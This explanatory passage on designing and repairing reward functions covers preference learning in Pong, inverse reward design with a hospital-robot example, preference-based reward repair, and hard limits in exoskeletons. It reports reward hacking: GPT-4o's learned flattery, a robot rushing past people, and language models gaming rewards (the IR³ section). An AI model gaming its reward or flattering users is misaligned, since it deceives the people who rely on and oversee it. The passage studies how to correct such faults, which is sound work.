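| Torque in the simulated robots | People could not see it at all | A written penalty |
| Pong | The comparisons covered only early play | Feedback throughout training |
| GPT-4o | People approved of flattery | Other signals, and tests for sycophancy |

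In the Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. They computed the answers automatically from the game's own score, so human error played no part. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to rallies that repeated endlessly. The reward was based on clumsy early play, so it captured only part of the game, and no new comparisons arrived to correct it once the program could keep a rally going. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over all of training, the later ones could correct such faults as they appeared.

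More answers would not have fixed GPT-4o in the same way, because if most people prefer flattery, a larger sample measures that mistaken preference more precisely. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which protects it from occasional slips but not from mistakes that all point in one direction. Facebook tried to get a more considered opinion than a click by surveying readers on whether a post had been worth their time, though readers can be wrong about that too.

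Demonstrations also contain errors. The drivers who wanted a gentler ride than the one they gave would have taught any program the wrong standard of comfort, however many hours of their driving it recorded.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers can also combine the two sources. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a formula that someone has written and asks what that person probably wanted. It assumes that the designer tried the formula in some test setting and kept it because the result there was good. In simplified form,

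P(written formula | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the behaviour that the written formula produces in the test setting scores under the intended reward, and β measures how reliably designers pick good formulas. The program then uses Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence, to infer from the written formula which rewards the designer might have intended.

The designer of the hospital delivery robot, for example, chose between a penalty of 2 points and one of 4 for each second near people. With a penalty of 2 the robot went through the lobby, and with 4 it took the corridor. The designer chose 4. Suppose the right penalty is either 2 or 6, equally likely beforehand, and β is 0.1.

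| Right fine | True score of the corridor | True score of the lobby | Chance that the designer writes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 27% |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 95% |

Seeing the designer set the fine at 4 therefore raises the probability that the right fine is 6 from 50% to 78%. Any fine above 3 would have given the same evidence, because it would have sent the robot down the same corridor.

Now the robot moves to a hospital where the shortest route crosses a wet floor. The crossing takes three seconds and saves 15 seconds, worth 15 points. The written formula has no term for wet floors, so a robot that took it literally would go straight across. The test building had no wet floors, so the designer would have written the same formula whether crossing one deserved no penalty or 20 points a second. The formula is therefore no evidence either way. If the robot treats both as equally likely,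 the average penalty for crossing is 30 points, more than the 15 it would save, so it goes round. A more cautious robot would plan for the worst case, a penalty of 60 points.

A robot this cautious would treat a new blue carpet much as it treats a wet floor, because the designer never wrote about carpets either. If the carpet covered every route, a robot that planned for the worst might not set off at all. The method also relies on the formula having worked in the test setting, so a program given one of the faulty formulas from Booth and colleagues' study would draw the wrong conclusions. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) overstates what inverse reward design does by crediting it with eliminating reward hacking.

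In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the program show the designer several candidate formulas and ask which is best. The program picks the candidates whose comparison would reveal the most about the intended reward. A choice between two mediocre formulas can be informative because it shows which fault the designer minds more. This method did substantially better than the original in new environments. The questions can stay simple because the program can infer a complicated reward from choices between weighted sums.

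### Repairing a written reward with comparisons

Inverse reward design involves questioning the person who wrote the formula, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, have people judge the behaviour the formula produces. They argue that repairing a reward by hand is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many specialists in other fields lack, while learning one from scratch can take a lot of data. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with the written reward and corrects it in rounds. In each round, the program trains on the current reward, people compare examples of the resulting behaviour, and the program updates the reward to fit their answers.

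The hospital robot shows why this could save effort. With a fine of 2, it had learned to rush past people, because that halves the time it spends near them:

| Trip through the lobby | Points for time | Seconds near people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, 60 s | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Rushing past people, 55 s | 65 | 5 | 55 |

If people consistently prefer the first trip, the repaired reward must lower the second trip's score by more than 15 points. Deducting slightly more than three points for each of the five seconds of rushing would be enough, and the rest of the formula can stay the same. If the reward were learned from scratch, people would also have to teach the robot that it should arrive, that delay matters and that an empty corridor is harmless, all of which the designer had already written down.

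The method can correct only faults that appear in the comparisons. If nobody sees a trip in which the robot rushes past someone, the error stays in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore include a new way of exploring to choose which behaviour people compare. The repaired reward also reflects the weaknesses of the people making the comparisons. Someone watching from above may not notice that a robot is noisy, and an impatient panel might approve of the rushing.

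### Keeping hard limits outside the learned part

In both of the exoskeleton studies that describe their limits, wearers chose only within bounds that engineers had set. Software computed a library of gaits that met physical constraints before Tucker and colleagues' volunteers tried any. The volunteers could choose a step of 8 to 18 centimetres, for example, and they controlled when each walk began and ended. Schäfer and colleagues let people adjust when the device helped but capped its torque at 12 newton metres, about 17% of the hip's peak torque in walking, to balance useful help against comfort.

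Comparisons are a poor way to learn such limits. People can compare two gaits they have tried, but researchers cannot make them fall to measure how much they dislike it. The data therefore contain few examples of serious danger, and a learned reward's scores for gaits unlike those in the data are extrapolations. A program that searches for the highest score may search among those gaits.

Even a learned reward that penalises danger would still trade it against other things. In a weighted sum, enough extra comfort can make up for a somewhat greater risk of falling. A hard limit, such as the minimum share of turns that Claure and colleagues guaranteed to weaker Tetris players, allows no such trade. It is also much easier to check, because an inspector can measure whether a motor ever exceeds 12 newton metres but cannot test every situation that a neural network might score.

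*IR³* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that have learned to game a reward. The method splits an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that encourages gaming. One proposed repair subtracts the gaming part with a fixed weight, so a large gain on the clean part could still outweigh the penalty. Another sets a ceiling, ε, on the average amount of gaming, raising the penalty's weight when the model exceeds the ceiling and lowering it once the model is back below. Because the ceiling applies to an average, a single answer can still exceed it, and it limits only the gaming that the method has identified.

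Engineers write hard limits by hand, and they can get a limit wrong as easily as they can get a weight wrong. Wandercraft's library covers a small fraction of the ways people walk, so a wearer's favourite gait may not be in it. Uber's caps on braking and jerk were also hard limits. They prevented the test car from braking hard for false alarms, but also for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.
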